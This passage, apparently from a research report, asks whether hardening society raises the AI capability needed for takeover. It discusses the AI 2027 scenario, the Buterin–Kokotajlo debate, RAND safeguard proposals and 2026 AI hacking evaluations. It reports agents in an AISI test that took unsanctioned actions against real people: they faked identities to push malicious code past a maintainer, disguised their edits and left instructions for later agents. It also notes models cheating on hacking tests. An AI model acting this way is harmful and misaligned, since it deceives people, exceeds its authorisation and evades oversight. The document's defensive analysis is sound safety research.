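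This result is encouraging for early hardening, but it relies on deterrence. In a simpler version of the model, attackers choose how much to invest in their capability. Prevention reduces the damage they can do, and therefore the return on that investment. In the numerical example, strong prevention cuts the attacker's investment by 98 per cent. If prevention halves the damage at each level of capability, attackers also build half as much capability, so total harm falls to a quarter.

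The second halving would probably not happen with a misaligned AI. Its capability comes from a developer who trains it to write software or do research, and a better-defended power grid does not make that training less profitable. Hardening might still deter the AI from attacking, but the AI would keep getting more capable. Total harm would then fall to half instead of a quarter, and the forces that let defenders win the arms race outright would be much weaker.

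Two other results transfer more easily. First, detection can push a determined attacker towards methods that defenders cannot detect. In one numerical example, heavy spending on detection raises the share of the attacker's effort that goes into such methods from 14 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Second, institutions left to themselves spend too little on prevention, because each ignores the danger that its weaknesses create for others. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring the best level of prevention cut expected harm by 39 per cent compared with letting each firm choose its own level.

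Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and concede that nobody knows how fast the attackers' AI capability will grow. They say that one rate decides "which side of every threshold the system sits on".

### Takeover and societal resilience

A limited search found no published model in which the probability of an AI takeover depends on how resilient society is. Existing work on resilience describes the relationship in words. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* defines one aim of resilience as keeping incidents below the level at which they become unmanageable, but gives no formula for that level. Gandhi and colleagues distinguish how easily a shock harms a society from how well the society copes afterwards, and a formal model would need to quantify both.

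Estimating the missing numbers is harder than writing the equations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the balance between AI's offensive and defensive abilities uncertain, so a modeller could not say with confidence whether better AI would make a given defence more or less effective.

A very simple model doesn't need most of this information. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues argue that once society is vulnerable, every deployment of advanced AI is "a roll of the dice" if anything can trigger a loss of control. If the chance of a loss of control were 1 per cent a month, the chance over five years would be 45 per cent. Hardening that halved the monthly chance would lower the five-year figure to 26 per cent, and the chance would take ten years to reach 45 per cent.

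## Disputes over written takeover scenarios

A written scenario can include things that formal models leave out, such as who owns the factories, who commands the army and whether those people trust their AI systems. Critics can also pick one step of the story, propose a defence against it and ask whether the takeover still succeeds. Several people did this in 2025. None of the exchanges produced a figure for the takeover threshold, but they show which assumptions make hardening look promising or hopeless.

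### How the scenario ends

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems become far more capable than people, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The scenario has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain slows down at a critical moment to make its AI's reasoning readable. In the "race" ending, it carries on, wrongly believing that it has solved alignment, and an AI called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world.

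For about three months in 2030, Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around the human population, until people get in its way. It then releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. These infect almost everyone without causing symptoms until Consensus-1 triggers them with a chemical spray, which kills most people within hours. Drones kill the survivors, such as sailors in submarines.

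The AI takes over well before this attack. By 2030 Consensus-1 has an enormous force of robots and drones, and OpenBrain's leaders have trusted its predecessors since late 2027. Defending against the diseases would save lives but wouldn't by itself return control to people.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on trends, wargames and experts' comments. They aimed for accurate prediction but presented the scenario as one of many possible futures, and Kokotajlo has since said that the team did not expect events to move quite as fast as the scenario describes.

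Readers can check a scenario's early predictions against events. In *SE Gyges' response to AI-2027*, a repost of another critique, a commentator who signs as S.K. checked the predictions for the summer of 2025. AI-2027 had forecast scores of 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming. S.K. found that the actual scores were about 60 and 67 per cent. The forecasts were somewhat too high, but even perfect forecasts would have been poor evidence about a biological attack five years later.

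### Buterin's case for defence

In a July 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to the race ending of AI 2027. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong with his comments, and others joined the discussion.

Buterin expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but he accepted its pace for the sake of argument. He objected that only one side seems to benefit from the new technology. In the story, cancer and ageing are cured by 2029, yet people's defences stay roughly the same. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

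To limit airborne disease, he proposed cleaning indoor air with ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps. Sensors would alert people within hours that they were infected. They would also check for genetic sequences nobody had seen before, which the standard PCR test can't do because it only copies sequences chosen in advance. New treatments would strengthen the immune system in general. He roughly guessed that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, quick quarantine threefold and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5.

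These give 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, which is within his overall estimate of 10 to 20. An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person. Epidemiologists usually put the R0 of measles, the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, at 12 to 18. Dividing that by 18 gives 0.7 to 1, so Buterin's claim that even measles would stop spreading just about holds. Dividing by 10, the low end of his estimate, gives 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would keep spreading.

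The multiplication also assumes that the measures reach everyone. The next table gives the results if each measure reaches only a random share of the relevant people or places.

| Share covered | Cleaner air | Quarantine | Immunity | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 times | 3 times | 1.5 times | 18 times |
| 90% | 3.1 times | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 11 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 2.9 times |

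Even the low end of Buterin's range requires nearly 90 per cent coverage. An engineered disease might also spread more easily than measles, and an AI with factories and drones could infect many people directly instead of relying on contagion. The sensors would still help then, because such a large release would be hard to hide.

Buterin imagined that a world with the scenario's technology could have stronger defences, including a wearable device that makes and injects treatments as infections appear. He admitted that his biological measures don't cover some threats, such as mosquito-sized killer drones and "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. He thought neither could give an AI the sudden, clean victory in the story.

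He expected a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous whatever people did, and put much of his hope in deterrence. If an attack would probably fail at least in part, an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk it. The earlier calculation of when an AI would attempt a takeover supports this view. An AI that values a successful attack at 100, a failed one at 0 and its present position at 90 would attack only if its chance of success were above 90 per cent. Deterrence works best on an AI with a lot to lose, but such an AI may already have most of the power it wants.

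Buterin named three preconditions for all this:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
- Consensus-1 can't hack every country's defences at once.
- Consensus-1 doesn't dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thought the first could go either way, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. Many pessimists consider the other two hopeless, so he argued for them at length.

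He expects defenders to eventually win against hackers. Software developers could use the same bug-finding AI as attackers and fix the flaws before release. Some bugs would survive because people's intentions are complicated, or because an unimportant program isn't worth securing, but he thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He also argues that if the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, thinking 2,400 times as fast as humans, can't produce code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

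In that argument, Buterin overlooks that the copies belong to the attacker in the race ending, so their skill at writing secure code does little to help the defenders. His other evidence was a graph of falling bug rates, which came from an AI-generated survey and assumes top-quality security methods. Power stations and hospitals also run a lot of older code. He acknowledged that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many bugs in the short term, and in a fast takeoff the defenders may not have longer than that.

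He wanted people to have AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, as a defense against persuasion. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker, which scans messages on the user's phone, is an early example. Someone facing a superintelligent persuader would then have an adviser that is only slightly less intelligent. Equipping everyone might take too long, so he would settle at first for equipping the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

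### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than his story, and that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular attack by preparing carefully. But he doubted that such a rival would exist. In the 2028 he imagines, the leading companies absorb their competitors or drive them out of business, so misaligned systems produce almost all new technology. Buterin's loyal advisers would not exist in the race ending either, because nobody in it works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

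His fellow forecaster Eli Lifland thought people might not need to build an aligned AI themselves. Even a reliable way to check alignment would be a serious obstacle for the AI systems in charge, which would have to stop people from discovering it. Lifland expected a superintelligence to be able to prevent the discovery, but thought this could be hard for a system only somewhat better than humans.

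The AI researcher Abram Demski made a more general objection. If the best AI systems all belong to one coalition, they can fail to invent a defence that would block its takeover, or can build a poor version of it. Hundreds of AI companies might not solve this, since they would train their systems with similar methods and data. If Demski is right, even a lot of new defensive technology might not raise the capability an AI would need for takeover.

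Davidson replied that sabotage would be risky for the AI. A company could ask it for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for another 50. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, the company would have some evidence of misalignment and could retrain it. He admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble.

Kokotajlo didn't expect the comparison to work anyway. He pointed out that outside experts could list ten reforms to stop OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, and that the company might well be pursuing none of them. This hasn't convinced people that OpenAI is malign, because they disagree about what it ought to do. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, objected that OpenBrain's staff have far more power over their AI than the public has over OpenAI. Kokotajlo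 granted that a company united in distrust of its AI would be in a different situation, but in his scenario the leaders trust the AI.

They also disagreed about how far behind a defender could be and still be useful. Kokotajlo feared that aligned systems six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, because the superintelligence would think of something they had missed or sabotage their work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected that aligning an AI would set a company back by more than three months.

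Davidson thought a delay of six months was fine, because both a takeover and the defences against it would involve years of physical construction. Suppose an attacker needs 24 months to build its army, and defenders need 15 months to install their equipment but start 6 months later. The defenders finish with 3 months to spare. With the same delay, if the attacker needs only 8 months and the defenders 5, the defenders finish 3 months too late. The scenario leaves about two and a half years between OpenBrain's decision to trust its AI and the attack, which supports Davidson's view, but the leading AI has that whole period to remove its rivals.

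Kokotajlo's fear that the stronger system will outwit the weaker one depends on the gap in capability, and a six-month lead creates a larger gap when takeoff is faster. With a steady doubling time of 4 months, a six-month lead is one and a half doublings. In the earlier accelerating example, where each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, a rival six months behind trails by about two doublings when the leader has completed 3, and by six when the leader has completed 10.

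Even excellent defences might not stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. Kokotajlo gave the example of France, whose power grid and networks might resist superintelligent hacking, but which would still have to defeat an army produced by the world's two largest economies. Finnveden suggested that a government could buy military AI from several companies, so that different systems ran different units. He acknowledged that the systems might all be misaligned and join forces to overthrow humanity.

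Davidson asked why AI systems would bargain with each other rather than with people, when a single defector could expose the rest. Finnveden favoured offering AI systems deals, but thought it less than 50 per cent likely that people would credibly offer them a large share of all future resources, even if that would secure safety.

Buterin preferred defences that make targets harder to attack over those that hunt for attackers, because a powerful AI could seize a central surveillance system. Kokotajlo answered that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour. He thought the best strategy for superintelligence was to ensure that the most powerful AI at any time is aligned. They still agree on much of the policy. Both oppose building a single dominant AI and hoping that it is benevolent, and Kokotajlo wants countries to govern advanced AI development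 jointly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, hadn't yet read the essay but doubted that people build defences in time. He asked why nobody had already made an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis. He noted that even Covid-19 had not led to a ban on laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to massive investment in defence. These examples concern willingness more than ability, but unbuilt defences don't raise the capability an AI would need for takeover.

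### What an alternative story could show

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, with one page on preparations that could start immediately, one on the point where events diverge, and up to three on how the misaligned systems fail to take over by about 2035. Kokotajlo predicted that the plan would fail because nobody would be able to build the loyal advisers until 2028, when the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. A pseudonymous reader, Shanzson, attempted such a scenario in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*. The AI Futures Project later published its own "Plan A", which *Introducing Plan A* (2026) connects with the question of what rising to the occasion would take.

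Writing a rival scenario is a good test of whether a defensive plan is consistent. It forces the writer to give dates, which exposes any defence that depends on a tool nobody could have built by then. But it can't show that the defence would be enough, because the AI could take a route the writer didn't think of. Demski criticised Buterin's essay on this ground, saying that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any plan people can describe.

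RAND tried a related method in which participants responded to a story as it unfolded. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on a series of exercises about a "robot insurgency", in which AI gains control of robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. Participants wanted better analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan to be in place before the crisis began. Their answers are useful evidence about what decision-makers would wish they had in an emergency, but the exercises couldn't test whether having it would have changed the outcome.

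### The case that hardening would fail

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares built their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly around their own story of a takeover by a rogue AI called Sable. The book's online supplement considers whether the world would be better prepared if the story began later. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that even a massive effort "probably wouldn't help much" against an adversary smarter than humans. That conclusion combines claims about cost, unforeseen routes and channels of influence, which need separate answers.

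According to the supplement, hardening the whole world against even the most obvious attacks would be the most difficult thing humanity has ever done. Even if American regulators made every laboratory screen its DNA orders, a laboratory abroad might accept a suspicious order for enough money. Screening against a list of known viruses would miss new ones, and a capable AI might fool a more intelligent check. Foreign spies can listen to American officials' calls through weaknesses in the telephone network that regulators have struggled to fix. These examples show how little people have done so far, but they are weaker evidence about what people could do with more money and better tools.

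AI might supply those tools, but according to the supplement, weak AI would fix only superficial flaws, and an AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous itself. The dispute then becomes one about the order in which AI abilities arrive, rather than about cost. Hardening by AI works if some system can find deep flaws while still being too weak, or too narrow, to take over. That seems possible, since finding flaws takes fewer abilities than taking over the world. Neither Buterin nor the supplement shows whether there is a useful gap between the level of ability needed to find deep flaws and the level needed to take over.

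According to the supplement, a superintelligence would most likely use a route that nobody can anticipate today. This claim is harder to answer, because a list of defences covers only foreseen routes and so cannot refute it. But a system only slightly better than humans might not find an unforeseen route.

The broadest claim is that a superintelligence with "any channel to affect the world for good" can also use that channel for ill. This seems right, and it implies that no AI can be both useful and perfectly contained. But an AI that commands a million robots can do much more than one that can only send mathematical proofs to an automatic checker. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Thane Ruthenis argued that even proofs would be unsafe, because a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the checker or in the human mind. That may be true, but an AI would need to be far more capable to take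 over that way than with the robots, so narrowing the channel still raises the capability needed for takeover.

### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building defences on limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. Some limits concern how much computation a problem requires, and others concern what anyone can learn from a signal or do to the physical world. Engineers would combine these limits into security procedures practical enough for people to follow, and would specify exactly which abilities they assume the attacker has.

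In one example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their encryption keys offline, block stray radio signals with a Faraday shield and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Against an AIvan that can discover new physics, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused.

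The one-time pad sets a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. If the message is five letters long, AIvan intercepts five scrambled letters. There are 11,881,376 possible five-letter strings, and exactly one key would turn each of them into the letters AIvan sees. Every key was equally likely, so the intercepted letters reveal only the length of the message.

But the pad protects the message only while it travels. Alice and Bob must also exchange the key, store it and read the message somewhere, and AIvan can attack any of those steps.

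AIvan might also persuade Alice to reveal the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and increases the chance of detection, and that defenders can require several people to act together. For example, five people could each hold part of a key that works only when all the parts are combined. If AIvan has a 50 per cent chance of persuading each person, and their decisions are independent, it has about a 3 per cent chance of persuading all five. Anyone who refuses can also raise the alarm. But if its chance with each person is 90 per cent, its chance with all five is 59 per cent. The decisions also might not be independent, because a single convincing emergency could sway the whole group.

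Vermeer and Heitzenrater call their proposal a hypothesis and don't promise perfect containment. They expect each layer to use up the attacker's time, computing power or energy, which gives people more time to notice and respond.

Otto Barten, co-author of the single domain theorem, welcomed the attempt but thought many of these safeguards had already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet worm reached machines with no internet connection, and a spy can get past encryption by manipulating someone with access. Barten was more impressed by requiring several people. He also saw a major advantage in protecting the targets themselves, because this works against any attacker, including one using an openly available model with its safeguards removed.

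Barten's most important objection is that the repeated, thorough security reviews the RAND paper calls for might take years, which is too long for a fast or even a medium-speed takeoff. If AI capability doubled every 4 months, it would double six times during a two-year review, so the finished review would assess the defences against a system that was long out of date.

Barten also doubted that defenders could protect enough targets. An AI might kill 1 per cent of the world's population and frighten the rest into obedience. To prevent that, defenders would have to guard nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, water supplies, power plants and perhaps self-driving cars, and each would need its own group of careful people. If an AI could try to get past 100 separate groups, with a 3 per cent chance of success against each, it would probably succeed at least once. People would easily notice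 repeated attempts, but that would help only if they could stop the next one.

RAND's work gives little reason to rely on improvised defences instead. In a companion paper of November 2025, Vermeer considered how to fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. Disrupting the internet could slow it down, but would also cripple essential services and probably wouldn't stop it completely. A specialised AI that hunts the rogue one would be more precise, but might escape control too. He concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to provide a reliable solution. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* accordingly says that people must develop their tools and plans long before a crisis.

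### Different facts and different takeoffs

Some of these disputes would shrink if everyone expected the same kind of takeoff. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described the worst case as a sudden leap, in which whoever first found a way to multiply computing power by 100, for example, might quickly find all the other improvements and take over everything. Kokotajlo has a similar fear about a six-month lead. He agreed that longer timelines would leave more room to develop and install defensive technology.

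A later takeoff and a slower takeoff would help in different ways. If takeoff began in 2035 instead of 2027, people could spend the extra years fitting air filters and rewriting software. But a rival developer would find it easier to keep up during takeoff only if takeoff itself were slower.

| Question in dispute | Would a slower takeoff help the defenders? |
|---|---|
| Can people install physical defences in time? | Yes, if they start early enough |
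| Can an AI six months behind the leader help? | Yes, because the gap in capability would be smaller |
| Will any leading AI be trustworthy enough to build defences? | Partly, because developers would have more time to work on alignment |
| Will people pay for defences before a disaster? | Only if they take the warnings seriously |
| Can a superintelligence find a route nobody foresaw? | Only by delaying the superintelligence |

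The argument between Buterin and Kokotajlo depends most on whether defenders have an AI that matches the attacker's capability and does what its owners intend. Barten and Martin treat AI defence as a contest between a hostile system capable of takeover and a defending system of this kind. Kokotajlo concedes that much of Buterin's case holds if defenders have an equally capable system. Without one, they have to rely on weaker tools and on whatever they built earlier.

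Demski's objection assumes that companies using similar methods and data would produce systems with similar faults. Researchers could partly test this without waiting for a superintelligence, by planting weaknesses in software, asking models from several companies to review it, and seeing whether they miss the same ones. If the models usually miss different weaknesses, a second company's AI would be a useful check on the first company's, as long as the two aren't cooperating against their users.

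## Tests of AI attackers against defended systems

Researchers can already test part of the hardening argument on real software. They have an AI system attack a target, strengthen the target's defences, and check whether only a more capable system can still break in. Most tests of AI hacking use a single level of defence, so they measure how quickly attackers improve but not how much a defence hinders them. A few studies from 2026 vary the defences, and in one, the weaker models failed every time against protections that the strongest models sometimes beat.

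### A network with nobody defending it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete them. The final objective is to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

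AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May. That version also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, a simulation involving industrial equipment that no model had completed before.

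With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

Both results provide little evidence about hardening, because the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

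The score also depends on how long the model can keep trying. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the test's limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On a monitored network, defenders would have many more chances to notice an intruder that needs so many steps.

AISI said in April that it would build networks with monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. By late October, its blog listed no post announcing results from one. AISI reported in July that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, which is a reason for caution about even the scores against undefended systems.

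### The same models with defences off and on

The most informative design tests the same models on the same targets twice, once with weaker defences and once with stronger ones. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) did this with 898 real security flaws in ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and similar browsers, and the core of the Linux operating system. A model had two hours to turn a given flaw into a working attack (an exploit) that ran code without permission.

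The first round left out standard protections that make such flaws harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues then switched the protections on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Exploits with protections off | Exploits with protections on | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
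| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The protections stopped all 38 exploits by the four weakest models but only 71 per cent of those by the strongest. This result would be expected if the protections raise the capability an attacker needs. It is the clearest experimental support for the third premise of the hardening argument, but it covers only one step of an attack.

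Release dates give a rough idea of the time gained. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview in April. The answer depends on how many exploits one counts as dangerous:

- At 15 exploits, Opus 4.6 qualifies with the protections off, and Mythos Preview is the first Anthropic model in the test to qualify with them on. The protections gained about two months.
- At 40, Mythos Preview qualifies either way, and Opus 4.6 doesn't. The protections gained nothing.
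- At 100, no model in the test qualifies with the protections on. The time gained is longer than the data cover.

In the middle case, one new generation of models passes both the old threshold and the raised one, which is the problem described earlier. The results for OpenAI's models are more encouraging. GPT-5.5 produced fewer exploits with the protections on than GPT-5.4 did with them off, so in that comparison the protections more than offset the improvement from one release to the next.

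The experiment probably exaggerates the protections' effect. It retested models only on tasks they had already solved, and a model might fail such a task on a second try even if nothing had changed. The protections are also already in wide use, and Wang and colleagues describe them as the result of decades of research. The table therefore shows how much worse things would be without them. Today's takeover threshold, wherever it is, already includes their benefit, so raising it would require hardening beyond these protections.

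More time helped the stronger attacker much more than the weaker one. In a longer run with the protections off, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. Cutting off an intruder early might therefore hinder capable models more than making each flaw somewhat harder to exploit.

The models also didn't always use the flaw they had been given. Mythos Preview got its code to run 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it exploited a different flaw, and the table leaves these out. GPT-5.5 did the same in 90 of 210 cases. Sometimes the model had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. This is a small example of how the easiest route determines the capability an attacker needs, so repairing one known flaw may not make a program much harder to attack.

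Results might differ for formally verified software, which ExploitGym did not test. Such software comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. The proof could rule out a whole class of flaws, however capable the attacker, as long as the specification is right and the attacker can't go around the program.

### Keeping access after a break-in

A second comparison covers a later stage of an attack, when an intruder already has access and tries to keep it after the defenders cancel its log-in details or restart the machine. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 128 such tasks, both with the systems' own security controls off and with them on. A model passed a task if it succeeded in any of three attempts.

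| Model | Tasks passed with controls off | Tasks passed with controls on | Second score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 | 17 | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 14 | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 13 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 | 11 | 26% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24 | 7 | 29% |

The best of the five models passed fewer tasks with the controls on than the worst did with them off. The controls therefore made more difference than the full gap in ability between the models.

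Here every model lost roughly 70 per cent of its passes, whether it had started with 24 or 52. In ExploitGym, by contrast, stronger models kept a larger share of their successes. The similar losses here resemble the effect of hardening that cuts every attacker's chance of success by the same proportion. That would be good news, because such a defence keeps some of its value as AI improves.

Chen and colleagues found that when a control blocked a model, the model mostly repeated the blocked command with small changes and rarely looked for another way in. The protection from such controls may not last, because developers are likely to train this weakness out of their models. Giving up on a failed approach is just as useful in ordinary programming. The five models tested are also too few to establish a pattern.

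These results don't show how many months of AI progress the controls would offset, because the test didn't separate DeepSeek V4 Pro from GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models tied when the controls were off, even though AISI found in its own tests that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them.

### AI systems on both sides

A defender can respond during an attack, unlike a security control, which stays the same. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.6 as an attacker on several simulated networks, first without AI defenders and then with them.

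On a network of six machines, the AI attacker captured all six of its targets when there were no defenders. With an AI defender on one important machine, it captured four, because it got in through a similar machine that had no defender. With a defender on every machine, it captured none. On a network of 30 machines, it captured 20 of 30 targets when there were no defenders, between 18 and 21 when one machine had a defender, and none when every machine did.

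The defenders achieved their perfect score on the larger network by making every server unreachable, which would have cut off a real company's own services too. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on earlier contests between AI attackers and defenders in which the result depended on what counted as a successful defence. The defenders succeeded 23.9 per cent of the time if they had to keep services available and 15.2 per cent if they had to prevent every intrusion. By those standards, neither side had a statistically significant advantage.

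Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran tests on two more realistic networks. On the first, modelled on a technology company, Opus 4.6 took full control of 11 machines in a little over 4 hours when unopposed. When another copy of Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker took 6 machines in about 12 hours, but still gained control of the company's central account system. The defender had changed the passwords but had not secured the monitoring system, which had recorded the new ones.

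The 8 extra hours give defenders more time to respond during an attack, but they help only if people are watching and can act within hours. They differ from the months between model generations because they don't postpone the date at which some AI can win.

On the second network, which had stronger passwords and other existing protections, the attacker captured nothing when a defender opposed it. But the experimenters ended that test after less than 7 hours, and the unopposed attacker had needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take everything. In one unopposed session of about 4 hours, it had captured only three machines. Part of the defender's success may have come from the shorter test.

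Another reason for caution is that the defenders had administrator access to all the machines and, on the two realistic networks, a 30-minute head start. The experimenters also ran each set-up only once or a few times, and several of them work for Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the realistic networks.

The study also can't show how much more capable an attacker would need to be, because it had only one capable attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried a weaker model as the attacker on the simpler networks, but it captured nothing even without opposition.

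Much of the dispute between Buterin and Kokotajlo depended on whether defenders would have an AI as capable as the attacker's and loyal to its owner. These experiments give the defender such an AI from the start. The defender still lost on one of the two realistic networks, because it missed the sort of thing that human security teams also miss.

Defenders can use AI attackers to find such oversights first. AISI had several leading models attack a test copy of its research platform, with the same detection systems and defences as the real one. Every model found problems worth fixing. Repeating the exercise after the repairs, with the same models and then with newer ones, would directly measure how long a round of hardening stays effective.

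### An attack that a person stopped

In July 2026 AISI unintentionally gathered some evidence about defences outside the laboratory. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. The agents had live internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

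In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and the agent created false identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

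The case shows that careful review can stop an attack by one of the most capable models of its time, even when the model lies to the reviewer. But a single case is too little evidence to estimate how often review would work. Even if reviewers caught such code only one time in five, there would be a 20% chance of seeing this outcome.

One refusal didn't end the attempt either, so a maintainer who correctly rejects malicious code may face the same attacker again. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

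The episode also suggests that better defences at one organisation might lead a persistent agent to attack that organisation's suppliers, or unrelated parties that are useful to it. The institute had misconfigured some of the tasks, so the agents wrongly believed they couldn't solve them within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards methods their operators never intended, although some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions.

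The institute can't yet say when the agents understood that the people were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. This makes little difference to a defender, since the maintainer would have needed to reject the code either way. It matters more for estimating how often models would attempt such things outside a test.

### From one network to a whole society

ExploitGym comes closest to testing whether stronger defences require a more capable attacker, and for the kind of target it used, they do. But each of these experiments measures only one step on one possible route to takeover. If an AI could take over by persuading officials, even a perfectly defended network would not raise the capability it needed.

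Testing on a single network also reveals little about an attacker that can try many, because even a small chance of success at each adds up. Whether one success helps the attacker depends on what that network controls. A poorly protected retailer might provide computing power or money, but breaking into it wouldn't let an AI disable an army's communications.

Network tests can also make takeover look too easy. The Last Ones test ends when the attacker has taken the network. A real attacker would have to keep its access while people searched for it, cut connections and restored backups. It would then have to turn control of some computers into lasting control over people with strong reasons to resist.

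TakeoverBench takes a broader approach, tracking AI progress on a list of capabilities it describes as necessary for takeover. Such a list can help people decide which abilities to watch, but how much of each ability is enough depends on the defences. In ExploitGym, for example, Mythos Preview scored 157 without certain protections and 45 with them. A model's score on a capability test stays the same when a country secures its power grid or stockpiles medicines.

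If the tests stay fixed, a rising score shows that AI has improved, but not whether society's defences have improved faster. A tracker would therefore need to repeat its tests against current defences to show the threshold rising. It would also need to record how much power people have handed to AI systems, since that can lower the threshold.

A more useful experiment would vary both the attacker and the defences. Researchers could keep several versions of the same network, such as one with known flaws, one with those flaws repaired and one with active defenders, and test each new model against all of them. The time between the first model to defeat one version and the first to defeat the next would be the delay gained from the added defences on that network. Repeating the test on systems that many routes to takeover would have to pass through, such as the data centres where an AI would run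 its copies, would give an estimate of how many months stronger defences gain there. It would not give a capability threshold for society as a whole.

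## How long detection and response take

Extra time helps only if people can notice a danger, identify it and act before the time runs out. Hardening that raised the takeover threshold by three doublings would gain about a year at recent rates of progress, but perhaps only a month if progress keeps accelerating. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems several times, and investigators reconstructed some of the break-ins almost to the minute. These timelines are early evidence of how long people take to respond to an AI attacker.

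### The incidents of 2026

| Incident | Occurred | Detected | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | By July 30 | July 30 |
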